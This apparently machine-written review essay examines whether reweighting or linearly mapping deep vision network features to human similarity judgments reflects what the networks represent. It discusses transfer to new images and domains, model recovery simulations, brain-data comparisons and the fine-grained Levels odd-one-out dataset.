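The 2016 check in which reweighting lowered the animal-naming score from 0.94 to 0.89 seems to bear on use, because it applied similarity weights to a different task. Peterson and colleagues used 1,740 photographs, which included cougars, leopards, lions and tigers. They trained one new classifier on VGG's original features and another on the same features multiplied by the square roots of a new, non-negative set of weights. (They call the score R², an unusual measure for a naming task.)

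In principle, a new classifier can undo any positive rescaling by adjusting its own weights, so the drop needs explaining. It cannot recover features that were given a weight of zero, and the elastic net penalty that Peterson and colleagues used often produces zeros. Small weights could also matter, because each classifier had 4,096 features but only about 1,450 training photographs. Many different solutions would fit those photographs perfectly, and the one a program finds can depend on the features' scale.

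Either way, the weighting discarded or reduced the weight of information that separates species. This makes sense if people rate the big cats as similar, since the classifier has to tell them apart. Peterson and colleagues suggest that worse performance with single labels may result from a more flexible system of categories.

The weights could predict similarity among the new photographs very well and still make the species harder to name. The drop is therefore not good evidence that the weights fail to generalize to new images, although Jozwik and colleagues cite it as a sign that they may. The drop also doesn't suggest that the ratings supplied missing structure, because rescaling the features can only preserve or remove the information in them.

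The check can't show what VGG uses, because it used two new classifiers instead of VGG's own. The pruning study by Tarigopula and colleagues gives better evidence, because VGG's own final layer still named most test photographs correctly with only about a fifth of its features or fewer. The features that predict similarity therefore also support much of VGG's naming, although random subsets of the same size might work as well.

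### Where the two views predict different results

The objections about axes and negative weights count against the claim that each weight measures attention to a property, but much less against the claim that the network makes the relevant distinctions. Someone who holds the first view can reply that human concepts lie along directions that mix many units, and that fitting barely improved predictions from the hand-built HOG and SIFT features.

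That reply requires something like a full linear transformation to find the mixed directions. As the serial numbers showed, such a map can easily take its structure from the ratings, so a pair-split score supports the first view less when the fit has more freedom.

A better test is to apply the fitted weights to new pictures from the same domain. Weights fitted to some birds should also work for other birds if the ratings only correct the network's emphasis, but most of the gain should disappear if the ratings supply the structure. If weights fitted to birds failed on chairs, the result would be harder to interpret, because the attention view also implies that people emphasize different things in different domains.

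Researchers could also fit weights to randomly rotated features. If each weight reflects how much people attend to what one unit responds to, predictions should get clearly worse after rotation. If they stay the same, the distinctions may still be in the network, but the individual units do not correspond to the properties people attend to.

The views also differ on how fitting should affect comparisons between networks. If the structure comes mainly from the features, a network that lacks it should still score badly after fitting. If it comes mainly from the ratings, fitting should give good and bad networks similar scores, so a high fitted score would be a poor way to tell which one resembles people.

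## Whether the fitted weights carry over to new images and new domains

Weights that reflect people's concepts should also work for photographs not used in the fitting. Peterson and colleagues tested this for VGG with an image-disjoint test, and the results appear below beside the raw and pair-split scores.

| Domain | Raw R² | Pair-split R² | Image-disjoint R² | Share of the gain that survives |
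|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Mixed set | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 33% |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 25% |

The last column gives the improvement on new photographs as a fraction of the improvement in the pair-split test. For furniture, the pair-split score is 0.48 above the raw score (0.67 − 0.19), while the score on new photographs is 0.16 above it (0.35 − 0.19), so one third of the gain remains. The other two thirds appear only when the test photographs were also used in the fitting. The score on new furniture photographs is little more than half of the raters' reliability of 0.65.

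R² averages 0.49 on new photographs across the six sets, so about 39% of the gain from reweighting carries over. Neither view, in its simplest form, predicts this partial transfer.

The gains on new vehicles, fruits and vegetables are only 0.07 to 0.09, and Peterson and colleagues give no error bars. Their test on new photographs also scores far fewer pairs, 1,140 of the 7,140 in each image set if they divided the photographs into six groups of 20. Still, the score rose in all six image sets. Jha and colleagues' 64-dimensional map also improved on the raw score for new photographs in every set.

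The animal set includes more than one photograph of some species, so a held-out zebra probably had other zebras in the fitting data. The fitted weights could then reflect how people compare zebras with other animals, which may be one reason why animals kept the largest share of their gain. A stricter test would hold out every zebra at once.

### Why most of the gain disappears

One explanation is that the weights fit individual photographs. Another is that about 100 photographs are too few to estimate 4,096 weights, even if the right weights exist. The same features can cause both problems.

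Suppose one feature responds to armrests, and only one of the 100 photographs used for fitting shows a chair with armrests. If the feature is zero for the other 99, the product of its values is zero for every pair of photographs, so the ratings contain no information about its weight. The ridge penalty then sets the weight to zero. If two new photographs both show armchairs, the armrests they share add nothing to the predicted similarity, even though the network detected them.

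Rescaling every feature to have mean zero and the same spread, as Peterson and colleagues may have done, creates a different problem. The armrest product becomes −1 for every pair that includes the armchair and about 0.01 for every other pair. The armrest weight can then correct the predictions for one photograph, like the red feeder weight in the bird example, without showing whether armrests make two chairs alike. With twenty armchairs in the fitting set, the same weight would have to work for all of them.

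If VGG's features capture the relevant distinctions but the weights are hard to estimate, the score on new furniture should keep rising as the fitting set grows, whereas if the features lack those distinctions, the score should level off well below the ceiling. Peterson and colleagues don't report how their scores change with the number of photographs, but Kaniuth and Hebart found, with other image sets, that reweighting helped more when they had more images. That supports, at least in part, the explanation that the weights are hard to estimate, and suggests that VGG's features could predict similarity judgments for furniture better than the score of 0.35 indicates.

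The number of weights seems to matter less than the number of photographs. Jha and colleagues' 64-dimensional map has 262,144 weights, 64 times as many as reweighting uses, yet it scored 0.33 on new images of furniture, against 0.35 for reweighting, and 0.57 on vehicles, against 0.58. Reweighting did clearly better only on animals. The comparison is loose because the two methods also normalise features differently, but it doesn't suggest that a much larger map must do much worse on new images.

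### New photographs of birds

Attarian and colleagues also found lower accuracy on new photographs of birds than on held-out comparisons. They plot the drop without stating its size.

Attarian and colleagues kept the fitting sets about equal in size, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain the drop. But this also made the test less demanding. Each comparison involves three photographs, so holding out a few photographs removes many comparisons. To keep about 90,000 of the 112,784 comparisons, they could have held out only about 15 of the 208 photographs, assuming that all of them appeared about equally often. Only about 40 comparisons would then have consisted entirely of new photographs, so most of the test comparisons probably mixed new photographs with familiar ones.

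The new birds also belonged to familiar species. The set had 13 photographs of each of 16 species, so holding out 15 photographs removed about one per species and left about 12 for fitting. A map could do well by learning to separate these 16 species, even if it learned nothing that would help with other species. Accuracy fell even with this advantage, so the map would probably predict choices about other birds less accurately than the 90.3% from the easier test.

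### Weights fitted to one domain and tested on another

Peterson and colleagues also applied the weights fitted on each set to the other five. The first row below gives the raw score for each test set, and the other rows give the R² for weights fitted on a different set.

| Weights fitted to | Animals | Vehicles | Mixed set | Fruits | Vegetables | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
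| Animals | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vehicles | 0.36 | – | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Mixed set | 0.41 | 0.21 | – | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Fruits | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | – | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Vegetables | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | – | 0.11 |
| Furniture | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | – |

In all 30 cases, weights fitted to another domain predicted people's ratings worse than no fitting at all on the same test set. The average score was 0.14, compared with a raw average of 0.37. Jha and colleagues likewise found that maps fitted to a single domain did not generalise well to the full collection.

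Peterson and colleagues expected this. Each domain covers only a small part of the space of possible images, so its ratings give information about only a few of the network's features.

That alone would explain why the weights don't help elsewhere, but not why they do harm. The ridge penalty probably causes much of the harm, because it pulls weights towards zero. Suppose a feature responds to wheels and is inactive for every fruit. Fitting to fruit ratings sets its weight to zero, because any other value would add to the penalty without reducing the error. The feature then contributes nothing when the same weights are used to compare vehicles, whereas raw similarity gives it a weight of 1. The fruit weights could therefore describe people's judgments of fruit perfectly and still do worse than raw similarity on vehicles.

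A different penalty would avoid this. Researchers could penalise each weight's distance from the average weight $\bar{w}$ instead of its distance from zero:

$$\lambda \sum_k (w_k - \bar{w})^2$$

A feature that the fitting images never activate would then keep the average weight, and the model's predictions for unfamiliar images would be close to raw similarity. Peterson and colleagues didn't try this, so the drop below the raw scores is weak evidence that the features lack human concepts.

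The results for fruits and vegetables are harder to explain this way. Features that respond to fruits probably also respond to vegetables, so a lack of data should have sent few of the relevant weights to zero. Yet weights fitted to fruits scored only 0.14 on vegetables, compared with 0.35 for weights fitted to other photographs of vegetables. Weights fitted to vegetables scored only 0.10 on fruits.

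Jha and colleagues found some evidence that fruits and vegetables share dimensions. They passed the photographs from all six sets through the map for each domain and compared the maps using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of one map's outputs that best match combinations of another's. The maps for fruits and vegetables had the most in common. This measure is largely unaffected by how strongly each map weights a dimension, so people may use the same properties for both domains but with different emphasis, which would fit the attention view. However, the analysis can't rule out that the weights transfer poorly because they partly fit individual photographs.

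In the same analysis, animals and vehicles were the second-closest pair. Jha and colleagues suspect that the photographs share backgrounds such as grass, sky and water. If so, the fairly high score of 0.36 for vehicle weights applied to animals may reflect the scenery as well as any concept that applies to both.

The animal set is also easier to predict than the others, wherever the weights come from. Weights fitted to vegetables scored 0.30 on animals, three times their score on fruits. Two zebras share so many features that almost any set of weights will make them similar, so a moderate score on animals isn't strong evidence that the weights generalize.

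The weights fitted to the mixed set scored 0.41 on animals, the highest score in the table, but only 0.11 on vegetables, even though the mixed set includes both. People rating a mixed set mostly compare things of different kinds, so their ratings may show that a carrot is unlike a dog but give little information about which vegetables are alike.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

If each domain gives information about too few features, combining domains should help. Peterson and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all six domains together, which raised R² from 0.30 to 0.60. This suggests that the same weights can serve very different domains. It doesn't show that people emphasise the same properties in all of them, because some features may matter almost exclusively in one domain. For example, a feature for wheels can have a large weight without affecting the predictions for fruit.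 A model can also raise its R² across the combined domains by predicting which domains have higher average ratings.

Jha and colleagues found that a combined map predicted similarity judgments well for animals, vehicles and the mixed set, but fruits, vegetables and furniture seemed to need their own features.

Peterson and colleagues then fitted weights to five sets at a time. According to the caption in their manuscript, the table gives "generalization performance leaving out a single domain". If so, it would be the best evidence that weights can carry over to a new domain, but the scores are hard to reconcile with that description.

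| Set left out | Reported R² | Raw R² | R² from weights fitted within the set (pair-split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Vehicles | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Mixed set | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Fruits | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The caption is very unlikely to be right. If it were, weights fitted without any fruit ratings would have predicted those ratings better (0.63) than weights fitted to them (0.53), and far better than weights fitted to other photographs of fruit (0.36), even though no single domain's weights scored above 0.11 on fruits. The score would also exceed the fruit raters' reliability of 0.57, though that alone is possible because the true ceiling may be higher.

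The numbers make more sense as scores on the five sets used for fitting. Animals are the easiest set to predict, so leaving them out should lower the score on the other five. Leaving out fruits or vegetables, the hardest sets after fitting, should raise it. The reported scores follow this pattern exactly, from lowest with animals left out to highest with fruits or vegetables left out. Each set would also contribute to five of the six scores, so the average of the six should be close to the score from fitting all the sets together. The average is 0.595 and the combined score is 0.60.

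This is an inference from the numbers, and the table may contain some other error. Either way, the table isn't evidence that weights fitted to five domains work in a sixth.

### Maps learned from judgments across many categories

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied a much wider range of objects. They fitted a full linear transformation to odd-one-out choices among triplets drawn from 1,854 kinds of object. They used two thirds of the objects for fitting and one third for testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. Of the original 1.46 million triplets, about 433,000 remained for fitting and 54,000 for testing. Each kind of object had only one picture, so the test used new kinds of object as well as new photographs.

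The maps carried over, but better for some networks than for others. For CLIP ViT-L/14, which learned to match pictures with captions, the share of choices predicted rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, about two thirds of the way to the ceiling of 67.2%. For GoogLeNet, it rose from 50.4% to 55.0%, about a quarter of the way. Both maps came from the same human judgments, so the difference probably comes from what the two networks' features contain.

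Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tested such maps on three other collections of human judgments. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the rank correlation with human similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.64 on one collection, from 0.36 to 0.73 on another, and from 0.26 to 0.69 on Peterson and colleagues' ratings. The researchers don't state which of the six sets they used, but it was probably the mixed set, because 0.69 is close to later results for that set and far above those within single domains.

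They also compared different penalties. The first map, which they call naive, used an ordinary penalty that pulls all of its weights towards zero. For the second they used a penalty like the alternative described above:

$$\lambda \,\lVert M - \bar{m} I \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of weights that transforms a feature vector, $\bar{m}$ is the average of its diagonal entries, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when $M$ multiplies all features by the same number, so the map departs from uniform scaling only where that improves the fit to human judgments. A third map, gLocal, was fitted with an added term that directly rewards keeping each image's close neighbours close.

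The researchers measured how much each map disturbed fine distinctions by checking whether 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the nearest neighbours they had in CLIP ViT-L's features. The naive map kept the same nearest neighbour for only 12.2% of the photographs, compared with 73.7% for the second map and 76.3% for gLocal. The naive map seemed to discard differences in pose, colour and number. Yet the naive and gLocal maps had the same rank correlation of 0.69 with Peterson and colleagues' ratings. Human judgments about broad categories evidently provide little information about how a map should arrange pictures that are already close together.

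Some of the changes within a category were extreme. In the original features, an otter and a warthog were 0.31 apart, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The naive map reduced this to 0.006, making the two almost identical, while gLocal left them 0.38 apart. This pair isn't typical, since it was among those that moved closest together, but it shows how a map can match people well on broad comparisons by erasing differences that would matter to anyone comparing animals.

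Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test within single domains in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted linear maps to the broad odd-one-out judgments, again penalizing departures from the original features, and tested the maps on Peterson and colleagues' ratings. The scores are rank correlations, and the single-domain scores are averages over animals, vehicles, fruits, furniture and vegetables.

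| Network | Mixed set, raw | Mixed set, with map | Single domains, raw | Single domains, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ViT-L | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| DINOv1 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CapPa | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| SigLIP | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The three ViT networks learned to label ImageNet photographs, and the two DINO networks learned without labels. CapPa learned to write captions, and SigLIP learned to match captions with pictures. The maps improved every network on the mixed set, by 0.22 on average. The average gain within single domains was only 0.01, and three of the seven networks got worse.

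Only CapPa and SigLIP gained much within single domains. They started lower than the DINO networks, and maps fitted to the broad judgments raised them only to about the same level, no higher than DINOv1 without fitting. Training with captions may have given them distinctions that their raw similarities underweight.

These maps did much less harm than Peterson and colleagues' transferred weights, which predicted worse than the raw features in every case. The penalty may be one reason, since it leaves features unchanged when the judgments give no information about them. But the maps were also fitted to far more pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

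Muttenthaler and colleagues saw no clear difference between the raw and fitted versions for fruits, furniture or vegetables. They suggest this is because the broad judgments include more animals and vehicles. They also point out that those judgments mainly concern differences between categories, and were surprised to find any benefit within a category. Jha and colleagues' combined map was also least adequate for these three domains, even though it had ratings from all of them.

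The same contrast appears in a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some triplets showed three different categories, and others showed three photographs with the same ImageNet label, which is narrower than a domain such as animals. On the different-category triplets, the maps improved all eight networks tested, raising average accuracy from 45% to 57%. On the same-label triplets, they made five of the eight worse, and average accuracy fell from 52% to 51%.

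## Whether a fitted score can identify a human-like network

Researchers also use fitted scores to rank networks. After fitting, CLIP ViT-L/14 predicted 60.6% of people's odd-one-out choices and GoogLeNet predicted 55.0%. Concluding from these scores that CLIP's features are more like people's assumes that the network most like people will predict their choices best once every network has its own fitted map. Researchers can't test this assumption with human data, because nobody knows in advance which network is most like people.

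### Model recovery

Artificial data can test it, because researchers know where the data came from. This kind of test is called model recovery. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a large one in four steps:

1. They fitted a full linear transformation for each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices.
2. They picked one of the fitted networks as the source and used it to generate artificial choices for new triplets of images.
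3. They refitted all 20 networks, including the source, to the artificial choices from scratch.
4. They checked which network best predicted artificial choices about images left out of the refitting.

Recovery succeeds if the source network predicts best, because the procedure has then identified the right network, as it would need to do with real people.

The artificial choices also have to be as noisy as human ones, or the test would be too easy. Avitan and Golan therefore turned each network's similarities into probabilities. For images $a$, $b$ and $c$, the chance that the network picks $a$ as the odd one out is

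$$P(a) = \frac{e^{s_{bc}/T}}{e^{s_{ab}/T} + e^{s_{ac}/T} + e^{s_{bc}/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for the dog and a candelabra, and 0 for the cat and the candelabra. With $T = 1$, the network picks the candelabra 67% of the time, the cat 24% and the dog 9%. With $T = 2$, it picks the candelabra only 51% of the time. Avitan and Golan adjusted $T$ for each source until its choices were as predictable as people's, which they put at 67.8%, slightly above the ceiling that Hebart and colleagues estimated.

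They repeated the procedure with each network as the source, using 30 random selections of images, which gave 600 runs for each amount of data. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time. With a few thousand artificial choices for fitting, the source network scored highest in fewer than 20% of runs. That share was still below half with about 100,000 choices and below 80% with 4.2 million.

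These rates are far above chance, so a fitted score carries some information about the source. But the simulation is an easier test than a real experiment, because the true source is always one of the candidates. No network in a real comparison is a copy of the human visual system, so the highest-scoring network is at best the closest approximation among the candidates.

One possible reason for the failures is that some networks have more features, and so more weights to fit. Avitan and Golan tested this by reducing every network's features to their 500 largest principal components, so that all the maps had the same number of weights, but recovery didn't improve.

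Avitan and Golan also added ten networks, most of them trained to match images with text, and recovery then levelled off near 70%. The winning network had the same kind of training objective as the source (labelled images, unlabelled images, or images with text) in 73.7% of runs. It had the same type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%, where guessing would be right about half the time. These figures are barely higher than the rate for naming the exact network, so when the wrong network won, it usually differed from the source in both training objective and architecture.

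### Why the wrong network wins

A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 repeatedly scored highest on artificial choices generated by other networks, so it was wrongly identified as their source. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place on average on the choices they had generated themselves.

To look for the cause, Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting to human choices had changed each network's geometry, meaning the full set of distances between its images. Their measure was 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting, so 0 means the pattern did not change. The change was 0.17 for the CLIP network that won too often, compared with 0.55 for EfficientNet-B7 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, two of the networks that were hardest to recover.

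Across the whole set of networks, a source had a smaller lead over a rival when fitting had changed the source's geometry more, and a larger lead when it had changed the rival's more. Sources also had smaller leads when their fitted features varied along more dimensions, but that result disappeared when Avitan and Golan measured dimensionality another way. The geometry result held with both measures of dimensionality, though it is a correlation across only 20 networks.

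A likely explanation is that the source has to learn its map twice. The first fitting moves its features a long way towards human similarities, and the artificial choices reflect these changed features. The refitting starts from the original features, with a penalty for changing them, and uses only about 990 of the 1,854 images. A network that was already close to human similarities has much less to learn, so it can predict the source's choices better than the source does.

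Fitting also makes the networks more alike. The correlation between two networks' distances was typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards, because every map had moved its network towards the same human choices. Only small differences then remain to tell the networks apart.

This makes a low fitted score hard to interpret too. EfficientNet-B7, NASNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 had some of the lowest fitted scores on the human choices. But when one of these networks generated the artificial choices, other networks often predicted those choices better than it did. So any of the three could have scored poorly on the human data even if it had been the right model.

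### The trade-off between fit and identification

An obvious response is to fit fewer weights. Avitan and Golan compared several kinds of map, from none to a full linear transformation. The table shows the share of human choices that the 20 networks predicted for new images. The averages are calculated from Avitan and Golan's published scores, and the number of weights is for a network with 1,024 features.

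| Map | Weights to fit | Average | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw similarity) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| One weight per feature | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Linear map to 30 dimensions | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Full linear transformation | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

More flexible maps predicted human judgments better, at least up to 30 dimensions, but they also made the networks' scores more similar. The gap between the best and worst network shrank from 17 percentage points with raw similarity to 9 with the full transformation. Some networks also changed rank. VGG-19 started 8 points ahead of SimCLR, a network trained without labels, and ended about 1 point behind it.

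Avitan and Golan then repeated the recovery test at each level of flexibility, using the same kind of map to generate the artificial choices and to refit the networks. More flexible maps improved prediction but made recovery worse. A researcher who chose the map with the best predictions would therefore choose one that distinguishes poorly between networks.

Part of this difference comes from how the artificial choices were generated. With no fitting, the sources are the raw networks, which differ a great deal and are therefore easier to tell apart. The sources resemble one another more after a full transformation, because all of them have been fitted to human judgments. The comparison doesn't show how well raw similarity would identify a source whose features had been reweighted.

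A network with the right features in the wrong proportions can fail a test of raw similarity. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two networks that both detect edges at every angle. One has the same number of detectors for each angle, and the other has mostly detectors for a single angle, so their raw similarities will disagree.

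### What a fitted score can still show

Fitting narrowed the gap between the networks' scores from 17 points to 9, which seems consistent with human ratings supplying most of the structure, since good and bad networks would then score similarly after fitting. But these scores come from new images, which the map could place only by using the network's features. The scores could also be similar because the networks carry much of the same information.

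The failures of recovery support this second explanation. When a rival predicts the source's choices about new images better than the source does, the information behind those choices must be decodable from the rival's features. These failures are therefore a reason to distrust rankings of fitted networks, but they aren't evidence that the networks lack the distinctions people make. A high fitted score on new images is reasonable evidence that a linear map can extract much of the information people use from a network's features, but weak evidence that the network resembles people more than another one does.

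These findings apply to single domains only by extension. Avitan and Golan's images show 1,854 different kinds of object, and none of these studies ran the same test on 120 animals or 120 pieces of furniture. Recovery might be easier within one domain if networks differ mainly in how they treat fine distinctions, or harder because there are far fewer images for fitting the weights. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* that a narrow domain makes the problem worse for faces, because natural faces vary over a limited range and different networks tend to make similar predictions about them.

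The datasets may also be too small. Attarian and colleagues' bird dataset is close to the size at which recovery failed more than half the time. Peterson and colleagues had far fewer ratings per domain, though each rating was an average and so less noisy than a single choice. VGG's slight lead over their other classifiers after fitting therefore gives little reason to think its features are the most human.

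### Similar results with brain data

Brain researchers face the same problem when they fit networks to recorded activity. Storrs and colleagues compared nine image classifiers, with 8 to 201 layers, to brain scans of activity in the inferior temporal cortex of 24 people looking at 62 images. They fitted weights to principal components within each layer, then to the layers themselves, and tested the result on new images and new people.

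Before the weights within layers were fitted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from one another. After fitting, none did, so a good fitted score did not single out one network. The fitted networks also predicted both the inferior temporal cortex and the primary visual cortex well, although the two regions have very different similarity matrices.

But fitting could not make up for missing features. It raised the share of explainable variance that was explained from 12% to 21% in networks with random weights, and from about 20% to 48% in trained networks. As with the photographs of animals, fitting helped most when the network had already learned useful features.

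Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, studied the problem with simulated brain scans, so they knew which model was correct. They generated responses from a set of 20 features, ten of which had an effect, and made a rival model by replacing one of those ten. They then compared the two models with and without fitted weights, testing both on new stimuli.

With little noise and 200 stimuli, fitting raised the true model's correlation with the simulated responses from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the true model's lead stayed at about 0.03. With more noise, researchers would have picked the true model 75.0% of the time without fitting and 72.2% with it, compared with 50% by guessing. When the noise was correlated across neighbouring parts of the scan, fitting lowered the rate from 72.8% to 67.6%, a statistically significant drop.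 This was a hard test because the rival shared nearly all of the true model's features, but networks trained on the same photographs may also share many features.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) comes closer to a single domain, street scenes, though it concerns ratings such as safety and beauty instead of similarity. It used EEG recordings from people who viewed and rated 55 scenes of Berlin. A linear map from a large version of SigLIP predicted ratings of new scenes with an average correlation of 0.87, the best of any network. But the network's raw similarities reached only 21% of the noise ceiling for the EEG recordings, the lowest of the 16 image-based models. Across models, how well a model predicted the ratings was not reliably related to how well it matched the recordings.

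Similarities computed from people's own ratings matched the recordings even less well, at 14% of the ceiling, so SigLIP's poor match doesn't mean that it represents the ratings in the wrong way. The recordings mostly covered the first half-second after a scene appeared, and may reflect visual processing that comes before the judgment. The result shows that a network can predict one human measure well and match another poorly.

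### Choosing images on which networks disagree

A set of images can distinguish two networks only if the networks make different predictions for it. Suppose one network rates the similarity of furniture by material and another by form. If every chair in the set is wooden and every table is metal, both networks will group chairs with chairs and tables with tables. Adding a metal chair separates the networks, because the first will rate it as more similar to the tables and the second as more similar to the wooden chairs.

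Golan and colleagues automated this idea for faces. They took six networks with the same VGG-16 design, each trained on a different task or set of images. They then used a face generator to adjust pairs of faces, aiming for pairs on which each network's artificial judgments would be predicted best by a second copy of that network, trained from a different random start. In simulations, they identified the source network more accurately with these pairs than with random ones, especially when the judgments were noisy.

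They then tested the pairs on 90 people. With ordinary faces, all six networks came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the rest. With the chosen faces, one network beat the other five. It had been trained to work out the shape and texture behind a computer-generated face, a task called inverse rendering.

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six kinds of network in a larger experiment, with judgments from 864 people. It used the judgments only to choose each network's best layer, not to fit weights. For random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted the judgments. For pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, four networks predicted the judgments clearly better than the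 other two.

However, the most human-like network depended on the kind of face people saw. The inverse-rendering network was among the best for computer-generated faces, while a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best overall on photorealistic ones. When Guo and colleagues combined all the results, three networks tied for first place, and all three remained well below the noise ceiling.

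Neither face study shows how much this would help after fitting. Golan and colleagues say their method can also compare networks whose weights have already been fitted, but both experiments used raw similarities. A full linear transformation fitted to the chosen faces might remove some of the disagreement they were designed to expose.

### Limiting what the map can do

Avitan and Golan suggest keeping the fitting but requiring the map's outputs to be non-negative, so that one dimension can't cancel another. This would make the dimensions easier to interpret, but it may not be enough to identify the right network. Storrs and colleagues used only non-negative weights, and their nine networks still had equivalent scores.

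Researchers can also limit how many units the map may use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports a test on single-neuron recordings in which the map could use between 5 and 1,000 of a network's units to predict each neuron. In the primary visual cortex, the trained network's advantage over a random one was easier to see with fewer units, and the gap narrowed only when the map could use hundreds.

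But the strictest map isn't always the best. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing a network only the kinds of map needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's, such as one mouse's from another mouse's.

One test of the idea used copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts. A good map should match the same layer across copies and still keep different layers distinguishable. Matching single units did poorly at both, and a very flexible map made different layers hard to distinguish. The best results came from a map that inverted the network's activation function, applied a linear transformation and then applied the activation function again.

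Thobani and colleagues conclude that good prediction and good identification need not conflict. Avitan and Golan's results are compatible with this, because they show a trade-off among the maps they tried. Telling layers or brain areas apart may also be easier than telling 20 trained networks apart. Thobani and colleagues' proposal is hard to apply to similarity ratings, because one person's ratings don't come with features that a map could transform to match another's.

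Whatever map they choose, researchers can run a recovery test on their design before collecting any ratings. With 120 photographs of furniture, for example, they would generate artificial ratings from each candidate network, add realistic noise, and check how often the network that generated the ratings gets the best fitted score. If the test fails even with a very large number of artificial ratings, collecting more ratings of the same photographs won't help, and they will need different photographs or a more restricted map.

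## Whether current networks still misfit, and whether training removes the misfit

If newer networks matched people without any fitting, the weak raw scores of VGG and the networks compared with it might only reflect old designs. The best evidence on this comes from the 2025 *Nature* study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose linear maps gained so little within single domains. They also retrained several networks, changing the features themselves.

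### Three photographs with the same label

The Levels dataset contains odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. It is named for the three levels of similarity at which its trials compare photographs. A coarse-grained triplet shows three different kinds of thing. A class-boundary triplet shows two photographs of one kind and one of another. In a fine-grained triplet, all three photographs have the same ImageNet label, so people might have to pick the odd one out of three golf carts.

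ImageNet has so many dog labels that a random sample would contain far too many dogs. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore sorted the 1,000 labels into 717 broader classes, including one for all dogs. To build a fine-grained triplet, they picked a broader class at random, then one label within it, then three photographs with that label. Five people judged each triplet.

As a result, no triplet shows three breeds of dog. Peterson and colleagues' domains are broader than the fine-grained triplets and narrower than the coarse-grained ones, so Levels complements the single-domain ratings but can't replace them.

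A network scores a point when its choice matches that of the majority of the five people, and guessing would score 33.3%. The table shows five networks that were trained to label ImageNet photographs, from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ViT-L.

| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 40.2% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| Inception v3 | 36.1% | 35.8% | 82.3% |
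| ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The classifiers got much better at class-boundary triplets over the years, but not at fine-grained ones. ViT-L scores above the level of agreement between people on class-boundary triplets, but it does worse than VGG-16 when all three photographs have the same label.

Other recent networks vary widely. On fine-grained triplets, the main article reports that most scored between 46.0% (ViT-B) and 57.7% (DINOv2), a range that leaves out ViT-L's lower score. DINOv1 scored highest, at 62.9%. On coarse-grained triplets, the article's range is 36.1% to 57.4%, and networks often fell further below human agreement. ViT-B was 26 points below it on coarse-grained triplets and 20 points below on fine-grained ones, while DINOv2 was about 5 points below on coarse-grained triplets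 and about 8 on fine-grained ones.

Training with labels may cause much of the fine-grained misfit, because it doesn't reward a network for representing how two photographs with the same label differ. ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same basic design and size, and both learned from ImageNet photographs, but only ViT-B learned the labels. DINOv1 scored 17 points higher on fine-grained triplets, and its raw rank correlation with ratings within single domains was about twice as high (0.47 against 0.23). Their training also differed in other details, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

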